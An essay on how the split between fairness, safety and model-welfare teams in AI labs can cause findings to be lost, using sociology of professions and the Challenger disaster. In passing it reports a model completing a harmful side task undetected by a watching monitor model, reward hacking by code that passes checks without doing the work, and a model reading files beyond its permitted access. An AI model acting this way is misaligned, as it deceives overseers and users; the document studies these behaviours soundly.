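# How the Division of Fairness, Safety and Model Welfare Work Inside AI Labs Shapes What Gets Noticed

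## Three kinds of work and the path of an unexpected finding

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, employ people to find problems in those models. Over roughly a decade, this work has split into three kinds. Responsible-AI work deals with bias, discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms to people and groups; fairness work is its best-known part. Safety work deals with models that might pursue unintended aims, help someone do grave harm, or escape human control. The part concerned with a model's aims is called alignment. Model welfare work is much newer and deals with the possibility that a model has experiences or interests that matter morally.

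Nobody is an expert in all three kinds of work, so some division of labour is sensible. But it means that when a model does something odd, the people who examine it were trained to deal with one kind of problem. It is hard to establish whether this changes what a company notices and acts on, because labs rarely publish how a finding moved between teams.

### What each kind of work asks

Fairness researchers study whether a system treats some people worse than others. They aim to protect its users and anyone it helps to make decisions about, especially members of groups that already face discrimination. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the contrast with safety as one of justice against control. In its account, ethics researchers tend to trace a failure to social systems that perpetuate old inequities, while safety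 researchers tend to trace it to a badly specified objective. Fairness staff often come from computer science and statistics, but also from law, social science and the study of how people use computers.

Fairness teams mainly work by asking the same question about different groups and checking whether the answer changes. They also audit systems, which means checking them systematically against a stated standard. In one common test, a model reads about a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and is asked who was forgetful. The text doesn't contain the answer, so a model that picks the older person has relied on a stereotype. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report published with the model, gives a score of 100% on ambiguous questions like this one.

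Safety researchers want to know what a model could do in the wrong hands and what it might do unprompted. They try to protect the public, including people who will never use the product. Most have a background in machine learning. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) seeks people who want to build and run machine learning experiments on the behaviour of powerful systems. Safety researchers use capability tests, which measure whether a model can do something dangerous, and red-teaming, in which people or other models attack it to draw out bad behaviour. In one test in the Mythos 5.1 card, the model gets an ordinary system-administration job and an instruction to complete a harmful side task without alerting a second model that is watching. It succeeded undetected in about 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and 13% with it.

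Welfare researchers ask whether anything can go well or badly for the model itself, and which easy precautions make sense while nobody knows. The question is hard to study because the main source of evidence is the model's own answers, which are a product of training. Researchers mainly use self-reports, preference tests and interpretability. To collect self-reports from Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 25 automated interviews on each of 41 questions and had the model rate its circumstances from 1 to 7. The ratings averaged 4.41, slightly above neutral, and in 93.9% of responses the model added that it might be answering positively only because of its training. In a preference test, researchers offer the model a choice and record what it picks. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings.

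*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue, 2025) combined self-reports with a preference test, comparing models' stated preferences with their choices in a virtual environment. The two correlated reliably, though more strongly in some models than in others, and small changes to the set-up altered the responses. Tagliabue remained unsure whether the method measures welfare.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) dates the consolidation of fairness and safety as research fields to the mid-2010s, and company teams followed in the second half of that decade. Welfare work came later. Anthropic made its first welfare hire in 2024 and announced a programme in April 2025. Anthropic's *Exploring model welfare* (2025) lists four existing efforts that the programme intersects with: alignment, safeguards, the model's character and interpretability. The list includes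 no fairness team. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Model Welfare* welcomes familiarity with moral philosophy or neuroscience but warns that it will not substitute for engineering skill. At Anthropic, at least, welfare staff seem to resemble safety staff much more than fairness staff.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the lab DeepMind, holds that AI systems feel nothing, which would mean they have no welfare to study. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he adds that training a model to think it may be conscious would make it harder to control. On that view, classifying an odd behaviour as a welfare matter is itself a safety problem.

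Two other departments do related work that is easy to confuse with these three kinds. Trust and safety staff enforce the usage rules on a live product, so they usually look at what users do with the model, such as running a scam or a coordinated hacking campaign. Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025), for example, describes building classifiers, programs that sort text automatically, to catch policy violations and attacks spread over many conversations. Product quality staff check whether the product works, and they treat an odd reply as a defect to fix and close. User complaints probably reach these two departments before they reach any researcher.

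### From observation to decision

Before an unexpected finding can change anything, someone has to notice it and categorize it, because a bug, a bias and a sign of misalignment go to different people. A person or team then has to take ownership of it and judge whether it is serious enough to meet a written or unwritten threshold. Finally, someone with authority over the release decides whether to act. A finding can be lost at any of these steps, and most of the ways this can happen don't involve anyone deciding to ignore it.

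What researchers notice depends on how they build their tests. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models a task, repeatedly rejected their answers, and scored the replies from 0 to 10 for expressions of frustration and despair. With prompts taken from ordinary user conversations, no model reached a score of 5 before the third turn. A tester who read only the first answer would have noticed nothing unusual.

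How a lab categorises a behaviour affects which questions its staff ask about it. In the summer of 2025, users of Google's Gemini posted screenshots of the chatbot calling itself a failure and a disgrace. In one case it then deleted the code files it had written. According to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'* (2025), Logan Kilpatrick, the company's product lead for AI Studio, described the problem as an "annoying infinite looping bug". That is a reasonable description of text that repeats itself, and it leads engineers to ask how to stop the loop. But a bug report gives them no reason to ask whether the state that produces the text also affects what the model does to a user's files.

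A problem is most likely to go unhandled when it belongs to two teams. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, warn that a clean split, with one side handling fairness and the other alignment, lets issues at the intersection go unaddressed. Their argument concerns research communities, and they did not measure this effect inside a company. But it can easily happen there too, because each team can assume in good faith that the other is handling the problem.

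The three kinds of work use different thresholds for concern. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic judged chemical and biological capabilities against named danger levels, but mostly compared bias and welfare results with those of earlier models. Such a comparison is less likely to reveal a fault that the earlier models shared. A behaviour that mildly worries three teams may also fall below each team's threshold, with nobody in a position to consider their concerns together.

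Even when a company decides to act on a finding, it may stop investigating too soon. Soligo and colleagues found that a short round of extra training on 280 pairs of responses cut high-frustration replies in one Gemma model from 35% to 0.3%. Their checks suggested that the training had also reduced the internal signs of negative emotion. They still caution that in more capable models, removing the expression without the cause might not remove the risk. A company under deadline could easily assume the problem was solved once the apologies stopped.

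Many findings do reach people who can act on them. Before the Mythos 5.1 launch, policy experts at Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping, even while discouraging it. The company changed the standing instructions in its consumer app, which partly fixed the problem. The behaviour fell within an established category that already had reviewers assigned to it.

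Many findings can be lost even if nobody suppresses them. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others. Then about 59% of findings (0.9⁵) reach a decision and get a response. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the figure falls to 33%. Real steps are surely not independent, and the sociologists Andrew Abbott and Diane Vaughan each give reasons to expect the losses to follow a pattern.

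### An invented example

In this invented case, a company is testing a new model as a coding assistant. When the model fails at a task several times in a row, it puts itself down more and more in its apologies, eventually calling itself worthless. It also starts to take shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the automatic checks without doing the job. Both behaviors happen more often when the user writes in a regional dialect.

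This combination is hypothetical, but each part has a real counterpart. In experiments by Soligo and colleagues, over 70% of eight-turn conversations with the largest Gemma model they tested reached a high frustration score, compared with under 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a counterpart to the shortcuts. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to the concept of desperation and rose with each failed attempt at an impossible coding task. When they artificially strengthened the pattern, the model cheated more.

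In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave models from four families the same reasoning problems in standard American English and in African American English, and every family did worse in African American English. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) paired sentences from seven German dialects with standard German and found that all the models they tested associated dialect speakers with negative traits.

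Suppose the case reaches each team in turn. Fairness staff would describe it as unequal quality of service. They would write matched prompts in the dialect and in the standard language, as Yang did, and compare how often the model answers correctly. This would reveal the gap in accuracy, but the test would end once an answer was scored, so it would not record what the model does after its third failure. A test like the book-club one would not help much either, because its questions name the group, which a user who simply writes in dialect does not do.

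To the safety staff this is reward hacking, meaning that the model satisfies the measure of success without doing the task. They would give it impossible coding problems, count how often it cheats, and perhaps look for the desperation pattern inside the model. They would have good reason to look there, since Anthropic found that strengthening the pattern sometimes produced cheating with no emotional language in the text. They would probably leave out who was typing. Suppose the model cheats in 2% of sessions in the standard language and 6% in dialect, and dialect makes up 5% of sessions (again, invented numbers). The model cheats three times as often in dialect, but this raises the overall rate only to 2.2%, an increase of 0.2 percentage points that looks like noise.

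Welfare staff would see apparent distress brought on by task failure. This would fit Anthropic's finding that negative emotion in deployed use of Mythos 5.1 came almost entirely from failed tasks. They would score the apologies, ask the model about them in interviews, and test whether it would leave the task if it could. But Anthropic ran nearly all its welfare evaluations of that model in English. A team that did the same, without comparing varieties of English, could document the distress thoroughly and never learn that dialect makes it more common. The user left with broken code would also fall outside the team's formal responsibilities.

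Product staff would log tiresome, repetitive replies. They would count complaints and abandoned sessions, and might cap the number of apologies. They could miss the shortcuts entirely, because they count code that passes the checks as a completed task. Trust and safety would have nothing to do, because no user has broken a rule.

These descriptions are all accurate, but they leave open whether dialect matters only because it makes the model fail more often. Researchers could test this fairly simply by giving the model impossible tasks in both dialect and standard language, so that it fails equally often in each. If the difference in apologies and shortcuts disappears, the accuracy gap is the cause, and closing it should help with the other problems too. If the difference remains, dialect has a separate effect. The experiment requires both the fairness team's matched prompts and the unsolvable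 tasks that safety and welfare researchers use, so someone has to know that both exist and think of combining them.

### The cases outsiders cannot count

Nobody outside the companies knows how often real findings go astray like this, and possibly nobody inside them does either. The public record of the Gemini episode, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173*, is based on users' posts on X and Reddit between June and early August 2025 and on Google's public reply. It doesn't show whether a Google tester had seen the behaviour before June or, if so, whom that tester told.

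Labs' own publications provide some of the missing information. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that an outside partner had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached, an incident the company rated as low severity. But the company chooses what to publish. A policy manager at a non-profit told Bo and colleagues that much of the evidence from labs comes from firms with a business incentive to make their models look robust.

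The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. A leak requires an employee who noticed something, thought it important and met resistance, so leaks mostly reveal findings that failed late, at the threshold or the decision. When a finding fails early, because no test could have caught it or because someone filed it as a bug and forgot it, no frustrated employee talks to a journalist. A lab that quietly repairs a fault before release leaves no public record either, so outsiders cannot distinguish it from a lab that never saw the fault. The number of silently dropped findings is therefore unknown, and simply scaling up the known cases would not give a reliable estimate.

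Independent testing of released models helps a little. Soligo's co-authors work at Anthropic, a competitor of Google. Their experiments showed that the distress-like behaviour could be found in Google's models, but could not show whether anyone at Google had already found it.

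## What theories of professions and of organisational failure predict

Sociologists have long studied how occupations divide up problems and how organisations miss warnings that their own members have seen. Their cases come from hospitals, law offices and the American space programme, and a software company may not behave in the same way. But historians and official investigators recorded these cases in far more detail than any lab has published about itself, and the cases give some idea of what to look for.

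### How an occupation claims a problem

In *The System of Professions* (1988), Andrew Abbott studied the work professions do and who else wanted to do it. Earlier scholars had mostly asked how an occupation acquires schools, associations and a code of ethics. Abbott defined professions loosely, as exclusive groups that apply "somewhat abstract knowledge" to particular cases, and called the link between a group and its work jurisdiction. When one group wins jurisdiction over a problem, another usually loses it or accepts a smaller role.

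Abbott broke professional work into three acts. In diagnosis, the expert picks out the facts that the profession counts as relevant and classifies the case as a problem the profession recognises. In treatment, the expert prescribes a response. Inference is the reasoning that connects diagnosis to treatment, and an expert needs it only when the right treatment isn't obvious from the diagnosis. A doctor sets a broken wrist with hardly any inference, but has to rule out one cause after another when a patient has an unexplained fever.

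In Abbott's view, a group's hold on a problem is strongest when the work takes a moderate amount of inference. If it takes almost none, a manager can give the work to cheaper staff. If every case takes a long and disputable chain of reasoning, the group has trouble showing that its answers are better than anyone else's. The group's hold is also weaker when nobody can measure its results, because clients then have little reason to prefer it, and when anyone can measure them, because outsiders can then judge the work and take control of it.

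Abstract knowledge lets a group claim new problems. Abbott's example is medicine, which took over alcoholism, obesity and hyperactivity in children by describing them as conditions that doctors could diagnose. Carrigan, in *Generative AI and the threat to the academic profession*, quotes Abbott's contrasting case of the American railway dispatchers. They knew how to move trains efficiently but never developed that skill into general knowledge that applied beyond the railway. Specialists in operations research now do essentially the same task, and the dispatchers' occupation no longer exists.

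The three acts can be applied to the invented coding assistant. It berates itself after repeated failures and takes shortcuts, and it does both more often when the user writes in dialect. One session log contains all the evidence: the user's wording, the apologies, the code and the test results. Diagnosis starts with deciding which of these to leave out, so the teams find different problems in the same log.

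The groups differ greatly in how much they have to infer. Product engineers infer almost nothing, because they can see the text repeating and stop it. Safety researchers infer from the shortcuts that training rewarded code for passing the checks, and they can test this with an impossible task. Fairness analysts infer from a gap between responses to matched prompts that the training data may contain too little dialect. Welfare researchers have to infer the most, because they reason from the model's words to a possible inner state, and training could have produced the words without any such state. On Abbott's account, their claim is the hardest to defend, however important the answer might be.

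One group's treatment can then destroy evidence that another group would have used, and each group stops when its own measure improves. A product engineer who caps the number of apologies removes most of what a welfare researcher would have looked at, but leaves the shortcuts in place. Adding dialect to the training data might narrow the accuracy gap, and the fairness analyst could then reasonably close the case even if the model still cheats whenever it fails.

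### Where groups settle their claims

A group has to persuade others that a problem is its responsibility. Abbott distinguished three arenas where groups make this claim: the law, public opinion and the workplace. A law can reserve a task for one group, for example by allowing only certain clinicians to prescribe a drug, and such laws change slowly. Public opinion affects whom people think of calling when something goes wrong. In the workplace, managers and colleagues divide tasks by assignment, bargaining and habit, and can divide them differently the next year.

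Abbott called the result a settlement. One group may win full control of a problem, or it may keep control but hand part of the work to a subordinate group, as English solicitors did when they left property transfers to managing clerks under very loose supervision. Two groups may divide the work as equals, as architects and structural engineers do. A group may also have only an advisory role, which lets it interpret or comment on decisions that another group makes. A hospital chaplain has roughly this position. Abbott thought an advisory role could be either the first foothold of a group that is gaining influence or the last remnant of one that has lost it.

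All of these arrangements could exist inside one AI company. A safety team that can hold back a release would have full control over the risks it measures. Fairness specialists who report to a product manager would be subordinates, and welfare researchers who write an assessment but have no say over the release would be advisers.

Sometimes no group is responsible for a problem, either because it is new or because the group that used to handle it has gone or lost its authority. Abbott called this a vacancy and expected neighbouring groups to move in, bringing their own definitions of the problem. In the late nineteenth-century United States, people took ordinary unhappiness to the clergy. As the clergy lost authority, neurologists and then psychiatrists took over, redefining a spiritual difficulty as a nervous disease and later as a psychological one. Someone with a spiritual complaint no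 longer had anyone to take it to.

Some vacant areas of work may attract no one. A review of Abbott's book, written for information professionals and also called *The system of professions*, describes professions as competing over problems that can be solved. A group gains little by claiming a problem it cannot treat, so an AI behaviour that nobody can explain may stay unclaimed longer than one with a known remedy.

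### Arguments that keep rivals out

Groups also defend their territory by contrasting themselves favourably with their rivals. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) called it boundary work when scientists attribute chosen qualities to science so that someone else's activity falls outside it.

Gieryn's best example is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public support of science. Tyndall presented science as empirical and useful when he argued against the clergy. Engineers' steam engines and telegraphs were more obviously useful than anything a physicist had made, so he presented science as pure and theoretical when he argued against them. Gieryn doesn't accuse Tyndall of bad faith, because both descriptions are true, but Tyndall chose between them according to his opponent.

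Gieryn argues that a group is likely to do boundary work when it wants to expand into another's field, push out rivals within its own field by calling them amateurs or pseudo-scientists, or protect its independence by blaming outsiders for the consequences of its work. A 1982 report from the US National Academy of Sciences is an example of the third. Government officials feared that the Soviet military was benefiting from American research and wanted stricter controls on publication. The Academy's panel sharply distinguished basic research at universities from its technological uses, and argued that the leaks came from those uses. But when the panel discussed funding, it stressed how much technology owed to basic research.

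Gieryn expected the same style of argument between specialties within science, so it should appear between teams in a lab too. Abbott's theory mainly explains why a finding is misclassified or not classified at all. Boundary work can explain cases where one team classifies a finding carefully but colleagues discount it because they consider that team's questions speculative or political. For example, if a lab's leaders accept Suleyman's view that AI systems feel nothing, they can't count any model behaviour as evidence about welfare, and a report that does so will look to them like a mistake.

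People whom a profession excludes can still be wrong. Gieryn also describes how anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh kept out the phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. The phrenologist George Combe held that anybody could check these claims, while the anatomists insisted that only specialists could. The anatomists were right about phrenology, even though they were also protecting their position.

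### How NASA got used to a damaged seal

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. The morning was unusually cold, which stiffened the rubber. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had objected to the launch.

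In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan traces the long history of damage to the shuttle's O-rings. When hot gas first eroded a ring, engineers tested the problem, thought they understood it and accepted it. The next launch went well. The erosion came back a few launches later, but the second ring in the joint held each time. NASA then waived the requirements for the rings instead of stopping the programme to redesign the joint. Engineers began work on the problem without much hurry, because even the worst erosion hadn't caused a failure. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Columbia Magazine's account of Vaughan's research, says that repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning.

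Vaughan's term "normalisation of deviance" describes how people gradually come to treat a departure from the design as part of how the machine works. In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes three kinds of evidence that help explain why shuttle engineers accepted damage that, in hindsight, makes them look careless. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none. Others were weak, because they came from circumstances so unusual that nobody expected a repeat. Eventually the signals became routine, and regular damage looked like proof that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Every flight also produced some anomaly, so one more did not stand out.

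When engineers found a cracked fuel duct in the shuttle's main engine, NASA did halt launches until they had fixed it, because everyone could see that the crack might destroy the shuttle. It delayed flights for clear dangers like this one, but not for ambiguous ones that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Vaughan attributes this to a culture of production, in which NASA's staff had come to regard meeting deadlines and budgets as part of good engineering.

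Vaughan also explains why nobody outside the project stepped in. According to Vaughan, everyone at the agency, including top managers, knew about the damage, but hardly anyone could judge how serious it was. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organisation divides its work and passes on information hides the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight. Before each flight, NASA held a four-level review that was open to all and deliberately adversarial. But reviewers at every level depended on the project engineers for their data, so the upper levels mostly confirmed what the lowest had concluded.

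Such dependence makes a set of reviews less likely to catch a fault. Suppose each of four reviews has an even chance of catching one. If the reviews are independent, at least one will catch it about 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). If all four rely on the same analysis and so succeed or fail together, the figure stays at 50%, although the paperwork shows four approvals in both cases.

NASA's internal safety staff could not supply a second analysis. They relied on the agency for money and authority, had lost people to budget cuts, and could not run their own tests, which might have contradicted the project's engineers. An external safety panel was independent but inspected only occasionally. The internal safety staff learned of a problem only if the engineers themselves called it serious.

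A lab that judges each new model against its predecessor could get used to a fault in much the same way. If its rule allows each release to be up to 10% worse than the last on some measure of bias or apparent distress, the rate could nearly double in seven releases (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95) without any release breaking the rule. A fixed limit would prevent this as long as nobody moves it, but NASA waived its own limit.

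After Challenger, a presidential commission told NASA to set up an independent safety office with direct authority over all safety staff. NASA created the office, but the safety staff at each space centre still reported to that centre's director and got their funding from the activities they were supposed to oversee. In 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its return to Earth after a piece of insulating foam damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles for years, and engineers had come to accept that too.

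The board that investigated Columbia found the same organisational causes as in Challenger, but this supports Vaughan's theory less than it appears to. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that Vaughan largely wrote the relevant chapter of the board's report, so the second case was not interpreted independently of the first. The documented facts about funding and reporting lines don't depend on the theory, and they carry over most easily to a company.

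### What the radiologists saw

The sociologist Ron Westrum studied a different kind of failure, in which something happens often but the relevant experts don't believe it does. In *Savants and Social Intelligence*, part of a 1978 paper on how scientists came to accept meteorites, Westrum calls the routes by which reports of anomalies reach experts a "social intelligence system". Reports are passed on poorly when they concern something the experts consider impossible. In a 1982 paper, Westrum applied the idea to what he called hidden events, with the physical abuse of small children as a main example.

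In 1946 John Caffey, a children's radiologist in New York, described six infants with bleeding around the brain and a total of 23 broken bones in their arms and legs. The parents had reported no accident that would explain the fractures. According to the historian Jennifer Crane, Caffey wrote only that the fractures appeared to come from injury. A few years later the radiologist Frederic Silverman suggested that some parents might not have noticed the injury, might have forgotten it, or might have caused it deliberately and denied it. Hektoen International (2022) counts at least ten medical reports of deliberate injury between 1956 and 1962, many of them in radiology journals, where most paediatricians were unlikely to see them.

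Radiologists had two advantages over paediatricians in recognising abuse. An X-ray can show fractures at different stages of healing, which are hard to reconcile with a single fall. Radiologists also typically saw the film and not the family, whereas paediatricians heard the parents' explanation first, had often known them for some time, and relied on them for the history of every other illness. Diagnosing abuse would have meant accusing the parents, and could have meant going to court. Crane quotes a *British Medical Journal* editorial that called doctors "naturally unwilling" to get involved in criminal proceedings.

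Westrum called a further obstacle the fallacy of centrality. Experts assume they would know about anything important happening in their field, so they take not having heard of something as evidence that it isn't happening. People who see an odd case may expect disbelief and keep quiet, and the lack of reports then reinforces the experts' view. Even after child abuse had a medical name, Ruth Kempe, a paediatrician who lectured on it around the United States, found that about half of her listeners thanked her for confirming what they had suspected. The others told her they had practised for years and had never seen any evidence of abuse.

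The name came from her husband, C. Henry Kempe, a paediatrician in Colorado. For *The Battered-Child Syndrome* (1962), Kempe and four colleagues asked hospitals across the United States how many such cases they had seen in a year. Seventy-one hospitals reported 302 cases, in which 33 children had died and 85 had permanent brain injuries. The team also asked 77 district attorneys, who knew of 447 cases over a similar period, including 45 deaths. These figures only count cases the respondents knew about, and some children may appear in both sets. Still, prosecutors knew of hundreds of cases at a time when many doctors thought the problem barely existed.

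Kempe's co-authors included a radiologist, a psychiatrist and an obstetrician. As Abbott's theory would suggest, their article turned scattered observations into a diagnosis, with physical signs that doctors could look for and steps they could take. Kempe later said he had chosen a "jazzy title" to get physicians' attention. By 1967 every American state had passed a law on reporting suspected abuse. A book Kempe co-edited in 1968 included chapters by a social worker, a welfare official, a lawyer and a policeman, who could deal with matters that X-rays don't show, such as who had hurt the child and whether it was safe to send the child home.

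Naming the problem also narrowed how doctors defined it. Crane shows that radiologists, eye specialists and dermatologists each argued that their own methods were essential to identifying the syndrome. Doctors usually restricted it to children under three, partly because they hoped older children could speak for themselves, and the reliance on X-rays drew attention away from what children said. The first group to define a finding may therefore leave out something that another group would consider central.

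Two cautions apply to Westrum's argument. His best-known examples all turned out to be real. Science Frontiers' *Blinded By The Night* (1985), a note on one of his articles, lists battered children, meteorites and the coelacanth, a fish scientists had thought long extinct. The many strange reports that experts correctly dismissed rarely become famous case studies. Wider reporting also takes up investigators' time. Reports of suspected child abuse in the United States eventually ran into the millions each year, and investigators could not substantiate a large share of them. Labs see huge numbers of odd outputs, and a lab that investigated all of them would soon have no time for the serious ones.

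*Getting information flow*, a later talk by Westrum (2016), describes a failure in which the witnesses readily believed what they saw. In 1992, American fighter jets and army helicopters nearly had an accident over Iraq. Members of both services talked about it in a bar they shared, but nobody reported it, apparently because nobody thought it was their job. In 1994, American jets shot down two army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people.

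Joint meetings are only a partial remedy. Westrum cites experiments by the psychologist Garold Stasser in which all members of a group knew some facts and only one member knew others. The groups spent their discussion on what they all knew. In the invented case, everyone at a joint meeting would know that the model apologises too much, but if only one analyst knows about the dialect, the meeting could easily end without anyone mentioning it.

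### How far a lab resembles a hospital

AI researchers lack much of what people usually associate with a profession. *The professions as an object of study* (2008), an essay on Abbott's book, emphasises the associations that oversee training and practice through licensing. No association licenses alignment researchers or can bar a fairness analyst from practising, and a company can generally choose which of its employees test a model. Abbott's definition does not require a licence. He considers abstract knowledge more important than a licence or a code of ethics, pointing out that beauticians can get licences and estate agents can write codes of ethics.

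The lack of a licence still makes a practical difference. A hospital manager cannot assign surgery to unlicensed staff, but an executive at a lab can assign bias testing to any engineer, or stop it, within a week. A lab team's claim to its work therefore rests mostly on the workplace, the least stable of Abbott's three arenas. The professions he studied settled their disputes over decades, while a lab team may last two years, so labs may not repeat the detailed patterns of competition he describes. His more basic point, that people classify a case with the categories they have learned, should still apply.

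Abbott himself gives a reason to doubt that the lines between teams are very sharp. Professions present clear boundaries to the public and in court, but at work people pick up one another's skills, and the official division of labour often bears little relation to who does what, as with the solicitors' clerks. The same should happen in a lab where researchers share tools and change teams.

This suggests a test. If training determines how easily knowledge passes between groups, findings should get lost less often between Anthropic's welfare and safety staff, whose training seems to be similar, than between either group and fairness specialists. If findings get lost equally often, the cause is more likely to be separate managers, budgets and meetings.

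Vaughan's theory does not depend on occupational differences. NASA's engineers had much in common, and information still lost its force as it moved up the hierarchy. So evidence of structural secrecy in a lab would not be evidence that its teams behave like rival professions. A division of labour also does not always cause trouble. *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2023) contrasts failure with air traffic control, which mostly gets things right. Controllers divide the sky into sectors and formally hand over each aircraft as it moves between them. But they have an advantage over AI researchers, because an aircraft appears on the next controller's screen whether or not anyone has described it correctly.

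### Four predictions

None of these sociologists was writing about AI labs, so the predictions below are inferences from their work. If a prediction fails, the most likely reason is a poor analogy.

1. Staff will file findings that fit no team's vocabulary as product faults or user error. Diagnosis requires a category, and "bug" is one that accepts nearly anything. It also comes with a treatment and a queue, so the person who files the report has done something sensible and can move on. A lab would contradict this prediction if it kept a list of unexplained behaviours, each with a named owner, and regularly returned to them.

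2. When two teams could claim a finding, it will go to the one with measured thresholds and a say over release. A team with a threshold can state what the finding means in terms that a manager can use, and a team with a say over release can do something about it. The finding will then probably take the form that this team's tests can handle, as abuse first became a matter of X-rays. Contrary evidence would be cases in which a fairness or welfare team kept the lead on a finding that safety staff could also have claimed.

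3. When a company dissolves a team, it will lose that team's ability to detect new problems even if it reassigns the duties. A manager can transfer a list of tests, but much of a specialist's skill consists in recognising a case that is not on the list. The new owners will also see the work through their own categories, as the neurologists did. This prediction allows for the old tests to continue with perfectly good results. What should stop is the discovery of new kinds of problem, so steady scores on an existing bias test would not refute it. New categories of finding at the old rate would.

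4. Teams with only advisory standing will record concerns that they cannot turn into decisions. Their assessments will grow longer and more careful while releases go ahead unchanged. Documented cases in which an adviser's concern delayed a release or altered a model would count against this, especially if they happened regularly. Even an ignored record could have some value later, since advisory standing is sometimes how a group gets its foothold.

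### The commercial explanation

A simpler account is that companies fix what is cheap to fix and play down what would delay a launch or embarrass them, and that their executives would make the same choices however they had arranged their teams. If so, the division of labour matters little, and someone who wants different outcomes should look at competition, revenue and who can overrule whom.

People at first explained the Challenger disaster by saying that managers under schedule and budget pressure knowingly overrode the engineers, which the website Psych Safety calls the conventional version. Vaughan replied that the managers had broken no rules and did not think they were gambling with lives. In her account, they followed the usual procedures, and those procedures led to a terrible decision. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of her book for people who work on patient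 safety, still counts schedule pressure as a cause, along with scattered knowledge and the habit of explaining away unwelcome results.

Dekker and Nyce, in *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, object that safety research has never taken power seriously enough, although power and politics are deeply involved in organisational accidents. The objection has some force, because an account made up only of structures and cultures can make a powerful person's choice look like something nobody chose. Vaughan's theory can include power, since she discusses the budgets that the White House and Congress imposed and the power that managers had over engineers. But explanations based on structure and on power are harder to separate than their supporters sometimes suggest, because executives also decide how work is divided between teams. If an executive gives the fairness team no say over releases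 because a say would be expensive, commercial pressure takes effect through the division of labour.

They do make different predictions for some findings. Acting on a finding may require a lab to give up a little or a lot, and it may be clear or unclear who owns the finding, which gives four combinations.

| Finding | If the division of labour matters most | If commercial pressure matters most |
|---|---|---|
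| Cheap to fix, one clear owner | The company fixes it | The company fixes it |
| Cheap to fix, no owner or several | It gets lost | The company fixes it |
| Costly to fix, one clear owner | It reaches a decision and often changes the release | Executives overrule the owner |
| Costly to fix, no owner or several | It gets lost | Executives ignore it |

Only the two middle rows help to decide between them. Anthropic's correction of the self-harm replies in Mythos 5.1 was easy and had a clear owner, so it belongs in the top row and supports neither side. A scandal over a problem that was hard to fix and had no owner would also support neither side. The most useful evidence would be a trivial fix that no one made because each team thought another was responsible, or a model that crossed a written danger level in the week of a launch.

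The stage at which a finding is lost also helps show whether commercial pressure or the division of labour was responsible. An executive can overrule only what someone has reported, so open conflict over money should appear late, at the threshold or the decision. Losses caused by the division of labour should mostly come earlier, when somebody has to notice and classify the behaviour. Leaks mostly reveal late failures, so the public record supports the commercial explanation more strongly than it should.

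Reorganisations offer another comparison. If a company moves or merges a team while its products and competitors stay the same, a change in what the team finds would point to the division of labour as the cause. Few reorganisations isolate the cause this well. Companies often dissolve a team because their priorities have changed, which could also explain why it finds less. A team that broke up because its manager left for a university would be a better case than one that broke up because of budget cuts.

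Commercial pressure can also act early, without any order from above. In his 2016 talk, Westrum warned managers that if they don't want to hear bad news, they probably won't. Staff who have learned this may stop running the tests that produce it, so an early loss doesn't rule out commercial pressure. The pattern of lost findings would help identify the cause. If staff mainly overlook problems that would be expensive to fix, they have probably learned what their employer doesn't want to know. If they overlook problems that are cheap to fix just as often, the division of work is the more likely cause.

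## Who owns what on paper: company frameworks, job descriptions and laws

If findings tend to go to the team with a threshold and a say over releases, it matters which teams have either. AI companies partly disclose this in safety frameworks, job advertisements and statements to governments, and a few recent laws specify what the companies must report. These documents show which team is supposed to own a finding, though another team may end up with it. Gaps in the documents still matter, because staff who haven't been assigned a problem in writing have to argue that it's theirs each time it comes up.

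### Teams for present and future models

In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) described three safety teams. Safety Systems worked on releasing the company's best existing models safely. Preparedness, a new team, would track severe risks, such as cyberattacks and help with weapons, from more capable models. Superalignment aimed to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI planned to give it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by June 2023. *OpenAI Outlines “Preparedness Framework” to Systematically Track and Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (McKay) described the teams as split between current models, the frontier (the most capable models under development) and future superintelligence.

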